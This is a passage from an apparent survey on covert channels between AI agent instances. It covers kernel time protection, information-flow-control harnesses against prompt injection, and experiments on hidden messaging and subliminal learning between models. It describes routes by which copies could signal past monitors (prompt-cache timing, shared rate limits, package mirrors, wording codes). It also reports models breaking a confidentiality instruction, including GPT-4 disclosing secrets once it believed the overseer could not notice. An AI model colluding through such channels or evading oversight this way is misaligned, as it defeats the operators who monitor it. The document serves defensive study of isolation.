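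### From measuring to proving

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) sets out to extend the seL4 proof to cover timing channels, because no measurement can prove that a channel is absent.

Buckley and colleagues couldn't compare exact sequences of memory accesses in two runs, because processors reorder accesses in ways that manufacturers don't document. Instead, they tracked a set of touched addresses, which contains every address the kernel might use while a partition runs. If this set always stays inside the partition's own share of memory, the accesses can't disturb another partition's share of the large caches, whatever their order. The kernel flushes everything else when it switches partitions. They proved that a kernel enforces time protection if it meets this condition and the hardware meets a list of stated requirements.

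The attempt also exposed a flaw in the earlier defences. A little kernel data has to stay shared, and Ge and colleagues had tried to hide its traces by loading all of it into the caches at every switch. Buckley and colleagues found that this doesn't put the caches into a known state unless one knows exactly how the hardware chooses what to discard, a problem the earlier measurements had not revealed. According to Sison's September 2026 talk *Where are we with Time Protection?*, the technique leaked in later tests when two partitions shared a large enough block of memory.

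As of that talk, the proof for seL4 was still under way, even for partitions that never communicate. Tracking the touched addresses had broken hundreds of steps in the existing proofs. Hardware is no longer the main obstacle, at least for research. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an experimental processor platform with all the features the proof needs. Ge had tested ordinary x86 and Arm processors and found that they lacked several of these features.

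Allowing messages makes the problem harder. Suppose the policy lets A notify B but forbids any flow from B to A. The kernel delivers the notice by writing to B's memory, and the time this takes depends on what B has been doing. A can then learn about B by timing its own sends. The kernel can avoid this by copying each message between separate memory areas at a constant speed, but Sison reports an overhead of roughly 19% to 34% per page of memory copied. This overhead would hardly matter for agents that exchange a few kilobytes of text.

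### Finding channels and living with them

Most of the software around an agent has no proof of this kind, so an operator has to look for channels by hand. Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013), in *The Confinement Problem*, describe a systematic way of doing so, Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix. The analyst lists every shared resource in the rows and every available operation in the columns. Each cell records whether the operation can reveal something about the resource (R) or modify it (M). For two instances with three operations, part of the matrix might be:

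| Shared resource | Fetch a package | Save a file | Call the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages the mirror holds | R, M | – | – |
| Free disk space | R, M | R, M | – |
| Remaining request allowance | – | – | R, M |
| Task instructions | – | – | R |
| Operator's log | M | M | M |

A row can contain a channel if one instance can modify the resource and the other can detect the change. The package mirror and the disk space meet this condition for the same reasons as in the toy package cache. The request allowance meets it because the provider refuses calls once the allowance runs out. The task instructions can't contain a channel because neither instance can change them.

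Neither instance can read the log directly, but if the operator publishes a summary of it on a page that B can open, B can read part of the log indirectly, and the analyst has to add an R. These indirect paths are easy to overlook, so the analyst should follow each resource through every program that copies from it.

Crowell and colleagues note that the method gives better assurance than earlier ad hoc searches but no guarantee. It can't find a channel through a resource that nobody listed. It also doesn't distinguish a channel that carries one bit a day from one that carries a million.

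Once engineers know a channel's rate, they can decide whether to tolerate it. Under the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria, a system should be able to audit channels faster than one bit in ten seconds, the lowest rate the criteria list. Even at that rate, a channel carries 8,640 bits (1,080 bytes) per day, enough for 33 encryption keys of 256 bits each. In one hour it carries 360 bits, more than A could send through 200 approve-or-reject verdicts.

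Ge and colleagues' channel carried 395 bits per second with a shared kernel and about 0.3 with separate kernels. The criteria would class the first rate as high (over 100 bits per second) and the second as acceptable (under 1). Ge and colleagues call the remaining leak closed or negligible, but it is about three times the rate at which the criteria called for auditing.

The criteria also apply to each channel separately, which suits a computer with a few users better than a fleet of agents. If 1,000 instances each leak 0.1 bits per second to the same reader, the reader receives 100 bits per second. An operator who sets a limit should probably cap the total leakage from the whole fleet over the whole task.

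### What two instances of a hosted model share

The seL4 proof assumes that partitions can't communicate through anything outside the machine. Two instances of a hosted model may violate this assumption whenever they call the model, because their requests go to the same provider. Outside their sandboxes they might share:

- **The model server.** If A sends a lot of work, B may have to wait longer for replies.
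- **Batches.** A server processes requests from several instances together, so the time B's request takes can depend on what else is in the batch. The grouping can also change how the hardware rounds its sums, which occasionally changes a word in the reply.
- **Prompt caches.** The server stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed, and replies sooner to a later request that begins with the same text.
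- **Rate limits.** If one allowance covers both instances, A can use it up and B's calls will fail. B doesn't even need a clock to notice.
- **Package mirrors.** A shared package repository is how supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI communicated in July 2026.
- **Web services.** Any site that stores or counts what visitors do can carry information from one instance to another, and the operator can't inspect most of them.

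An agent can often observe timing even without a tool for the purpose. If it can read the clock in two successive tool calls, the difference between the readings includes the time the model took to reply between the two calls.

Prompt caches show how protection between customers can fail to protect instances from each other. If instance B sends a long text and the reply begins unusually quickly, B can infer that somebody sent the same text recently. A provider can close this leak between customers by giving each customer a separate cache, but an operator's instances usually run under one account, so they would still share a cache. To close the leak between instances, the operator needs a separate cache for each one.

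Giving each instance a separate cache can add a lot of processing, because instances often start from the same long instructions. If 1,000 instances share instructions of 20,000 tokens, a server with a common cache processes those 20,000 tokens once, while a server with separate caches processes 20 million. As with the toy package cache, the server can avoid this repetition by loading the common instructions before the run and letting no instance add to them or remove them. Only the text that differs between instances then needs a private cache.

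### Which components an operator has to trust

A system's trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for its security guarantee to hold. It should be small enough for people to check. For the seL4 proof, it consists mainly of the hardware, compiler, start-up code and initial configuration, since the proof covers the kernel's C code.

Agent software makes a poor trusted component. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the program that runs an agent to an operating-system kernel, since it controls which tool calls run. They examined four popular such programs, including OpenClaw, which can read a user's files and email and install new skills. All four programs put trusted and untrusted data into one model context and enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming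 text, so an attacker who takes over that code can also bypass the permissions. OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities within about six months of its release.

The alternative is to put the controls outside the agent, as *Kairos* does with its monitor. *Kairos* runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and treats only the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer as trusted. The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, far less than the time a model takes to reply.

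However, the threat model explicitly excludes covert channels, and the design assumes only that the model provider is honest. An honest provider can still run two instances on one server with a shared cache. Guaranteeing that A can't signal to B would also require adding the provider's scheduler, caches, rate limiter and hardware to the trusted computing base, along with every outside service that both instances can reach. An operator can't inspect most of these, and nobody has proved noninterference for anything close to the whole set.

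### What full separation would cost

The straightforward solution is to give each instance its own model server and no other network access. This is expensive mostly because requests from different instances can no longer be batched together. A server has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and one read can serve every request in a batch. If a server can handle 50 requests in about the time it takes to handle one, separate servers would need up to 50 times as much hardware for the same work, before counting any idle time.

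Instances could instead take turns on one server in fixed time slots, with a full reset between slots, as partitions do under seL4. This needs less hardware, but it also gives up batching and wastes any time an instance doesn't use. Another option is to release every reply a fixed time after its request. If most replies take 10 seconds and the slowest takes 60, hiding all the variation would make most calls take six times as long.

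An operator could also deny the instances access to real time. Ge and colleagues mention systems that show each program only a virtual clock, which advances with its own work. They consider it infeasible to hide real time except in extremely constrained scenarios. An offline evaluation might be constrained enough, since the harness controls almost everything the agent sees. The harness would also have to measure time limits on the virtual clock. Otherwise, an instance could tell how busy the server was from how much work it finished before the deadline. Even with a virtual clock, instances could still signal to each other through full disks or refused requests.

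Few operators need to separate every instance from every other. If an operator worries that agents will tip off their reviewers, it can put all the author agents on one set of servers and all the reviewer agents on another. Each set can still use large batches and a common cache, so the extra cost might be small for a big fleet. Authors could still signal to one another, as could reviewers, but no path from an author to a reviewer would run through shared model hardware. The operator would still have to separate the two groups' package mirrors and web access, and control the reports and verdicts that have to pass between them.

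## Information-flow control built for language-model agents

The reports and verdicts that instances send one another, the files they read and the tool calls they make all pass through the harness. Since 2025, several research groups have built harnesses that label this data and enforce rules on where it may go. These harnesses are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or email. The same labels can also help with the different problem of keeping two copies of an agent from signalling to each other.

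### Label, join, check

These harnesses repeat three steps, which Microsoft's *Information-flow control* sets out in plain terms:

1. **Label.** When a tool returns data, the harness attaches a secrecy label, such as "public" or a list of permitted readers, and a trust label, "trusted" or "untrusted".
2. **Join.** When the data enters the model's context, the harness joins its labels with the context's. Mixing trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. Whatever the model writes next gets the joined labels, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context influenced which words.
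3. **Check.** Before each tool call, the harness compares the labels with a policy for that tool. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks a person.

In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to handle some unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales, and only Alex and Priya may read it. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't authorised to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so the harness won't let it reply to Marco on its own. The check doesn't depend on the reply's content, so it would also block a simple "thank you".

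*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its own harness, a context's labels can only get stricter. An agent that reads one untrusted web page early in a long task may therefore be unable to make a payment for the rest of the task.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured how such checks affect task success on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and plants attacks in the data they read. With no attack under way, turning the checks on cut the success rate of a simple GPT-4o agent from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on messaging tasks. Success on travel tasks didn't fall, since many of them need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context.

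### Keeping restricted data out of the main conversation

The usual remedy is the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planner model decides which tools to call but never receives untrusted data. That data goes to a quarantined model, which can't call tools. The harness stores tool results in variables, which the planner refers to by name.

Suppose a user wants an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner requests the emails, which are stored in one variable. It then has the quarantined model summarise them into a second variable, and sends that to the colleague. An instruction hidden in an email could still ruin the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add a payment, because the planner never reads the instruction. The planner's context also stays trusted for later steps.

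The pattern works less well when the next step depends on the data. For example, if the agent should create a calendar entry only when an email contains a meeting request, the planner has to find out whether any email does. Harnesses vary in how they handle this.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, the planner first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as an address, it calls the quarantined model like a function. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and a policy function checks these records before each tool call. An injected instruction can change a variable's value but can't rewrite the program.

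Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking catches every flow. CaMeL's use of Python is part of the difficulty. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists exceptions and the language's ability to inspect its own code among the features that prevent strong guarantees, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

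FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last. It hides a value in a variable only if showing it would make the context's labels stricter. When the planner needs a hidden value, it can open the variable and accept the stricter labels, or have the quarantined model answer in a fixed form such as yes or no. The label records the answer's form, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text because an attacker controls only one bit.

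FIDES has a noninterference theorem for trust, under which untrusted data can't affect anything the harness labels trusted. Garby and colleagues note that the theorem covers one fixed kind of agent loop. For secrecy, Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It requires that if two data stores contain the same public data, running the same fixed sequence of tool calls on both must leave their public data the same.

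Explicit secrecy prevents an agent from copying a secret into a public place, but it doesn't cover how the secret affects which calls the agent makes. If an agent calls one public tool when a secret figure is high and another when it is low, both sequences can satisfy the property, even though anyone who sees the calls can tell whether the figure was high or low. Costa and colleagues chose this property deliberately, arguing that full noninterference would in effect forbid any tool call with public effects after any call that might read a secret, which would make most agents useless.

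In tests of FIDES without the checks, 152 injected attacks succeeded against the simple agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, and FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the simple agent, or 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. So a better planner recovers some of the usefulness lost to the checks without weakening the policy.

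### The branch a program does not take

Labels are easy to track when a program copies a value but much harder when a secret only influences which steps the program runs. Security researchers call the second case an implicit flow. In Denning's early example, a public variable changes only when a secret one is zero.

Suppose a flag starts out true and public, and a program sets it to false if a secret is false. A harness that updates labels as the program runs will mark the flag confidential when the program changes it. But if the secret is true, the program skips the change, so the flag stays public. A later step can then publish the flag, which reveals that the secret is true.

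Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL's interpreter, which raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. Examining both branches before running anything can fix such a flaw. So can stopping a program as soon as it tries to change something public inside a branch that depends on a secret. With the second fix, the example program would stop at the forbidden change if the secret is false and continue if it is true.

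The second fix still leaks a little information through whether the program finishes. Termination-insensitive guarantees permit this on the assumption that a bit or so per run does little damage. That assumption fails if something outside the labelled program restarts it every time it is blocked. CaMeL has such a retry loop, and Garby and colleagues point out that repeated runs could reveal an entire secret one bit at a time.

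### LLMbda and its theorem

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close these gaps. A program can send a prompt to a model, receive a reply, run code in the reply, and copy or clear the conversation. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. If a program tries to add a prompt to a public conversation while in a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter stops it.

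They proved that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Take two starting points that differ only in data an observer may not see. Let P₁(o) and P₂(o) be the probabilities that the run finishes and the observer sees o. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish, including those that a label check stops. The property requires that there be a single set of probabilities Q(o), adding up to at most 1, such that

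P₁(o) ≤ Q(o) and P₂(o) ≤ Q(o) for every o.

Intuitively, the property requires that the two cases could be made identical only by letting more runs finish. If every run finishes, P₁ and P₂ each add up to 1, so both must equal Q. The property then becomes ordinary probabilistic noninterference, under which the observer learns nothing.

The property allows more leakage when many runs fail. For example, a program might guess a secret bit at random, get stuck if the guess is wrong, and otherwise print the guess. Whichever value the secret has, the program prints that value half the time and never prints the other. Setting Q to one half for each output satisfies the requirement, even though every answer the program prints is correct.

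Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on this leakage. The statistical distance between the two cases, which measures how far their probabilities differ, can't exceed the average probability of not finishing. So if at most 1% of runs fail to finish, whatever the secret is, an observer who sees one run can guess a fifty-fifty secret correctly at most 50.5% of the time. An operator relying on the theorem should therefore count blocked and abandoned runs and limit retries.

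To find Q, the proof uses an imaginary version of each run that skips any step as soon as its label becomes too secret for the observer, and puts an empty value in its place. This version can't get stuck on the steps it skips, so it is at least as likely as the real run to reach each result the observer might see. It also never uses the data in which the two starting points differ, so it gives the same probabilities from both. Its probabilities can therefore serve as Q.

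Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the theorem. The interpreter that calls the model is also written in Lean, and another theorem shows that it follows the language's definition. Together, these results come much closer to a guarantee about running software than a proof about a design alone would. The proof does not cover the network connection to the model, which it treats as an unknown source of replies.

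### Endorsement

Strict trust labels make some ordinary tasks impossible. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the account number comes from data that the harness labels untrusted. Making the payment therefore requires endorsement, the rule-governed way of treating untrusted data as trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues show how endorsement can save the user work. Suppose an email contains ten to-do items, each requiring an action that needs trusted data. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve each of the ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again. They deliberately left out a matching command for declassification. Whether to release private data often depends on the situation, so they prefer to have the user approve each tool call that would release it.

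In LLMbda, endorsement is an explicit command, so a reviewer can find every place where a program uses it. A program might have a quarantined model sort an email into one of n categories, and then endorse the category. An attacker who wrote the email could influence which category the model picks, but only by at most log₂ n bits. A second theorem shows that the secrecy guarantee holds whatever untrusted data an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses.

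### What the benchmarks measured

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda called Randori and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first practises on an imitation of the outside world, where it can correct mistakes in its plan without picking up restrictive labels. It then runs the finished plan on the real data. Garby and colleagues ran each of the 16 tasks under nine different attacks, three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs.

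The attacker succeeded in two of the 1,296. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file. Without endorsement, the harness blocked both the attack and the genuine payment.

They also ran CaMeL on the same tasks. With MiMo-v2.5, one of the models they used for both agents, the results were:

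| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 31 of 48 (65%) | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | 26 of 48 (54%) | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't complete, so its totals are lower.

Turning on CaMeL's checks cut the number of completed tasks roughly in half, with a similar drop for GPT-5.2, from 32 to 18. Randori completed far more tasks with its checks always on. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Randori enforced only some of CaMeL's policies and could endorse data. The margins of error are also around 20 percentage points, because there were only 16 different tasks.

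The table also suggests that most of the protection against injection comes from separating the planner from the data. CaMeL stopped about 99% of the attacks even with its checks off. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

AgentDojo's attackers target the agent by writing to files, emails and web pages, and none of the attacks come from the agent itself. The success rates therefore provide little evidence about an agent that tries to leak information, and the theorems matter much more for that case.

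### Memory between tasks

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task. In practice, many agents keep notes between tasks, and an attacker's text can stay in those notes until the agent uses it in a later task. For example, an agent might store the details of a fraudulent invoice on Monday and pay the invoice on Tuesday.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives stored data the same protection as new data. For each request, the planner writes one complete plan in a very restricted language. The harness checks the plan before running anything, applying the labels to both sides of every branch. If a plan fails, the task ends and the planner cannot revise it. SPA stores each result with its labels, and any later plan that retrieves the result also retrieves the labels. Later planners see only a description of the result.

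With the label checks on, the attacker's success rate was 0.0% on AgentDojo and 0.2% on a new version in which later tasks build on earlier ones. But the checks also made the agent less useful when no attack was under way. On AgentDojo it completed 29.0% of its tasks with the checks on, compared with 53.0% when they were off. On the new version it completed 35.3% with them and 62.5% without. Most of the loss came from the checks rejecting plans in which an untrusted result led to an action that required trusted data, as happens in many legitimate tasks. Memory was a smaller problem, since agents still retrieved a stored result in 89.9% of the cases where they needed one and it was available.

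Labelled memory helps separate instances, because a shared store of notes is a storage channel. However, SPA's planner writes the descriptions that later planners read. Girrens and Wang can allow this because they trust the planner and never show it the stored data. If two instances shared such a store, an earlier planner could use the descriptions to pass information to a later one. It could pass on what it knew from its own task, but not the contents of a file, which it never saw.

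### Recovering from a blocked action

Kravchenko and colleagues built the APPA harness to help agents continue after a block. They proved that its labels only get stricter, and that no further reading can clear a block caused by an untrusted context or an unauthorised recipient. The agent may be able to continue if a program registered in advance cleans the data, for instance by removing names, or if a registered authority issues a ruling. A ruling covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged.

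Avoiding the stricter labels in the first place is better. An APPA agent can start a temporary branch of its conversation, have the branch read untrusted data, and receive one of a fixed set of answers, while the main conversation keeps its old labels. This gives much the same protection as a permanent quarantined model, but the agent can wait to create the branch until it needs one.

APPA also checks the labels that a call would produce, not just the current ones. This matters when a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A harness that checked only the labels before the call would find nothing confidential and allow the email.

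Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes. They observed no successful attack in the 1,320 that had APPA's protection, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. They describe the result as a guarantee that every exception is authorised and recorded, not as general noninterference.

### Two instances as two forks

An operator can apply LLMbda's theorem to instances A and B by writing both as parts of one program. LLMbda's fork command runs part of a program in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps only the result. The program starts with the instructions both instances share, then forks once to run A and again to run B. It labels A's task "A" and B's task "B", and neither label may flow to the other. A's copy of the conversation gets the label A as soon as A's task enters it, and so does everything A writes after that.

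Suppose an observer who may see only public data and data labelled B watches two runs in which A has different tasks. By the theorem, the probabilities of what the observer sees must satisfy the requirement above, and they must be equal if every run finishes. A can't affect that data by setting a variable, adding to a conversation, writing code or choosing a branch. The same argument with the labels swapped covers B's influence on A.

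The theorem guarantees only that A's data will be labelled, so it doesn't stop B from reading that data. Suppose the program models a package cache that both instances can use. Whatever A adds has the label A, and if B lists the cache, the listing has that label too. The harness still has to check the label and keep anything labelled A out of B's conversation.

The theorem makes no assumption about what the model is trying to do. It treats the model as a source of replies, each with some probability, so it covers a model trained to signal to its copies. It also covers any code a reply might contain. An operator therefore doesn't have to guess which signals A might try, as long as those signals stay inside the program.

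The guarantee depends on these conditions:

- **Every data source is inside the program.** Garby and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of how they model tools. A real package mirror or website keeps its own state, and if A changes it, the change reaches B without a label unless the operator adds one.
- **The conversation alone fixes the probabilities of each reply, and the model samples each reply independently.** A hosted model that processes requests in batches can violate this, because B's reply might then depend on A's traffic.
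- **Time doesn't matter.** LLMbda runs one step after another and has no clock, so it can't represent leaks through response times or a shared processor.
- **The labels are right to begin with.** The operator has to label A's and B's data correctly when it enters the program.

The last condition needs attention because existing products don't generally label data by the instance that wrote it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES in May as part of the company's Agent Framework. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Microsoft also worked with GitHub on a server that labels everything from a private code repository "private" and "trusted". If two trials shared a private repository, each would read the other's notes as trusted data. These labels are sensible against an outside attacker, but they wouldn't have kept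 hints in the git history from reaching later trials.

### If the model itself wants to signal

Most of these harnesses treat the planning model as trusted. Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. state this assumption, which is reasonable when the attacker is an outsider who writes emails. But some of the rules depend on it, so an operator who drops the assumption also has to change those rules.

The clearest case is the rule for outgoing messages. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if the recipient has permission to read it, or if the agent made the decision in a trusted context. The second condition is a form of robust declassification. If nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, the release presumably reflects what the user wanted. A sample policy Microsoft published for Teams messages works the same way.

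An agent can signal without an outsider's instructions. Its context can be entirely trusted, in which case the second option lets it send a confidential file to anyone. To guard against colluding copies, an operator should require the recipient to have permission in every case. This would block more legitimate messages or send more of them to a person for approval.

FIDES's explicit secrecy also protects poorly against this threat, because it doesn't cover the choice of which tools to call, and a signalling agent controls that choice. An outsider can exploit such choices only by manipulating the agent, and Costa and colleagues reasonably expect little to leak that way. But two copies of one model might find it much easier to agree on what a choice means.

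CaMeL's separation holds up better because its planner writes the program before any tool results exist and has no access to their contents. A malicious planner could still write a program that branches on a secret, which CaMeL's tracking doesn't fully cover. The quarantined model does have access to the secrets, but the values it returns keep their labels even if it is malicious.

LLMbda gives the strongest guarantee of the five. Garby and colleagues say that if a plan contains no endorsement, even a fully compromised model can't violate the policy, provided that the labels are right and every sensitive tool checks them. If the model may write endorsements, it can relabel untrusted data as trusted at any time, but it can't use endorsement to make secret data public. An operator who wants to keep A and B apart should therefore use secrecy labels.

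APPA treats the model as untrusted, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the model can't forge a ruling or widen what an authority may approve. They note that a malicious branch can still return a false answer from the permitted set, so each branch that chooses among K answers can pass on up to log₂ K bits. APPA also allows the authority to be another language model. If that model is another copy of the agent, its rulings offer little protection against collusion.

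SPA's checks apply to a plan whoever wrote it, although Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude alignment failures from the threats they consider.

When the policy allows A to send B a note, all five harnesses can check the note's labels, but none can establish whether A chose the wording to send B a hidden message.

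## Experiments on hidden messages between language models

Labels can establish that A may send B a note, and the theory of hidden messages limits how much hidden information the note could carry. Only experiments can show whether language models use that capacity. What an experiment shows depends on where the code for hiding messages came from. If researchers tell a model which code to use, success shows that the model is able to use it. Such runs are also good for testing detectors, because the researchers know what the detectors should find, but they are poor evidence of what agents do unprompted. A code that appears without instructions is better evidence of that, though only for agents working under the rewards the researchers chose.

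### Early results, 2024 and 2025

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, mostly by asking them to perform each skill directly. In their group test, a sender had to get a hidden message to a receiver while an overseer model read the exchange. GPT-4 succeeded about 26% of the time. When two copies of GPT-4 had to choose a hiding scheme separately, they chose the same one about 56% of the time for simple schemes and 16% for complex ones. GPT-4 could encrypt text with a shared key only when it had a tool for running code.

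Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the time lacked advanced skills at hiding messages, and that monitoring and standard security would probably contain the risk. They also found that these skills improved with general capability, and warned that an overseer no more capable than the colluding models might fall behind.

In one case study, GPT-4 acted as an investment adviser with inside information that it was told not to share. It refused until the researchers supplied knowledge that it shared with the user and believed the overseer lacked. It then disclosed the information in hidden form. The study was a demonstration that gave no success rate, and the researchers had supplied the means of hiding the information. Still, the model obeyed the instruction only while it expected the overseer to notice a violation.

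*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training pressure would produce hidden signals. According to *Despite Instructions*, the researchers applied this pressure either by updating the models' weights or by leaving the weights unchanged and having separate learner models read labelled results and rewrite the agents' instructions. Collusion emerged with both methods. However, the learners had access to the right answers and could revise the agents' strategies between attempts, and two isolated instances would have no such help.

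### Channels that formed despite a prohibition

*Despite Instructions*, from September 2026, describes experiments without an outside learner. In the main one, the sender works for a security company and the receiver for a customer. Both have the same public report on a security incident. Only the sender knows which of four network connections is malicious, and it is told to keep this confidential and write a short update based on the report. Another model, the monitor, sees the report and the update, and blocks anything that the report doesn't support or that looks like disclosure. The receiver then chooses a connection to block. Nobody gives the agents a code, but both learn whether the receiver chose correctly, and the sender also sees which connection it chose.

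Five models each played the sender in ten games of 60 rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol was always the receiver and the monitor. After each game, the researchers tested the pair on 16 more cases, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Sender | Correct choices | Updates delivered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
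| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Opus formed a channel in three of its ten games. Sonnet scored below chance because the screening rejected most of its updates and each rejection counted as a failure. The researchers suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold. That is plausible, but Sol and Terra also had a receiver from their own model family, unlike the two Claude models. Luna's result shows that having a receiver from the same family isn't enough.

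To test whether the wording carried the secret, the researchers replaced Sol's final updates with updates it had written for other findings. The receiver followed the replacement in all 160 decisions. When the researchers replaced every update with one standard reply, the receiver's accuracy fell to 27.5%. This is close to the comparison in the definition of noninterference, because the researchers changed only what came from A and observed whether B's behaviour changed.

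A stricter monitor might not have helped much. The researchers judged that 228 of the 320 final updates by Sol and Terra added nothing to the report and were free of one obvious kind of code. The receiver identified the finding from 220 of these when it could draw on its history with the sender, but from only 63 without that history, which the monitor also lacked.

Naming one of four equally likely connections takes two bits, and at 98.8% accuracy each update conveyed about 1.9 bits. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take more than 130 updates. But the only secret here was which connection was malicious, so this is the situation Schroeder de Witt worries about, in which a tiny leak contains everything that matters.

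Nobody asked the agents to create a channel, but the reward encouraged one, because the team scored only when the receiver found the connection that the sender was supposed to keep confidential. The experiment therefore shows that capable agents can learn to satisfy a reward by breaking a prohibition, but not that they would signal without a reason to.

The result also depends on the details of the task. In an earlier version that forbade disclosure, only two of 20 pairs of Sol agents met the researchers' criterion for forming a channel. When the rules allowed signalling, all seven pairs did. The version with two successes used a different public report, monitor and kind of feedback, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference.

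### What memory and feedback contribute

In a simpler experiment, the sender chose among four ready-made summaries of a public report, and the receiver guessed a secret value from the choice. Nine pairings of models played 15 games of 24 rounds each. Six of the pairings beat chance, and pairs of Sol agents reached 95%.

In a follow-up with 20 matched games, Sol pairs that kept their histories reached 94.7%. Clearing the sender's history throughout reduced this to 38.8%, and clearing the receiver's reduced it to 24.7%, which is chance level. In another comparison, pairs that stopped receiving feedback after eight rounds finished at 58.1%, while pairs that kept receiving it finished at 87.5%.

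Lampson's rule that a confined program must be memoryless therefore looks useful. An operator can start a fresh reviewer for each report and not tell the author which verdicts were right. Shortening the memory without erasing it is unlikely to be enough once a channel exists. In the incident task, a receiver that kept only its last eight rounds still chose correctly 95.6% of the time with Sol as sender. A fresh start also helps less if the two instances already interpret wording the same way, as copies of one model sometimes do.

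Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the main obstacle for capable agents is now agreeing on a compatible steganographic scheme, more than having the skill to use one.

### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also influence each other when one trains on what another wrote. Cloud and colleagues reported an odd case of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

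1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love owls, then continues lists of numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.

Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and that traits also passed through code and written reasoning. Nobody gave either model a secret code, and the procedure does not require the teacher to intend anything.

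Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that uses less computing power by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student that trained and answered under the same system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, but only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

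Feng and colleagues argue that the cause is regularization, meaning anything that holds a model close to its starting point during training, and that LoRA is only one example. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. Penalizing the size of the weight changes strengthened the transfer, as did using more distinct examples. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also observed transfer without LoRA, in a small model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new training tasks tried. Calling the effect an artifact therefore seems too strong, although it clearly depends a great deal on the training settings.

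Cloud and colleagues had concluded that transfer through numbers requires teacher and student to share a base model. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose histories they could compare closely. They counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and measured how far the preference had risen in those cases:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
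|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

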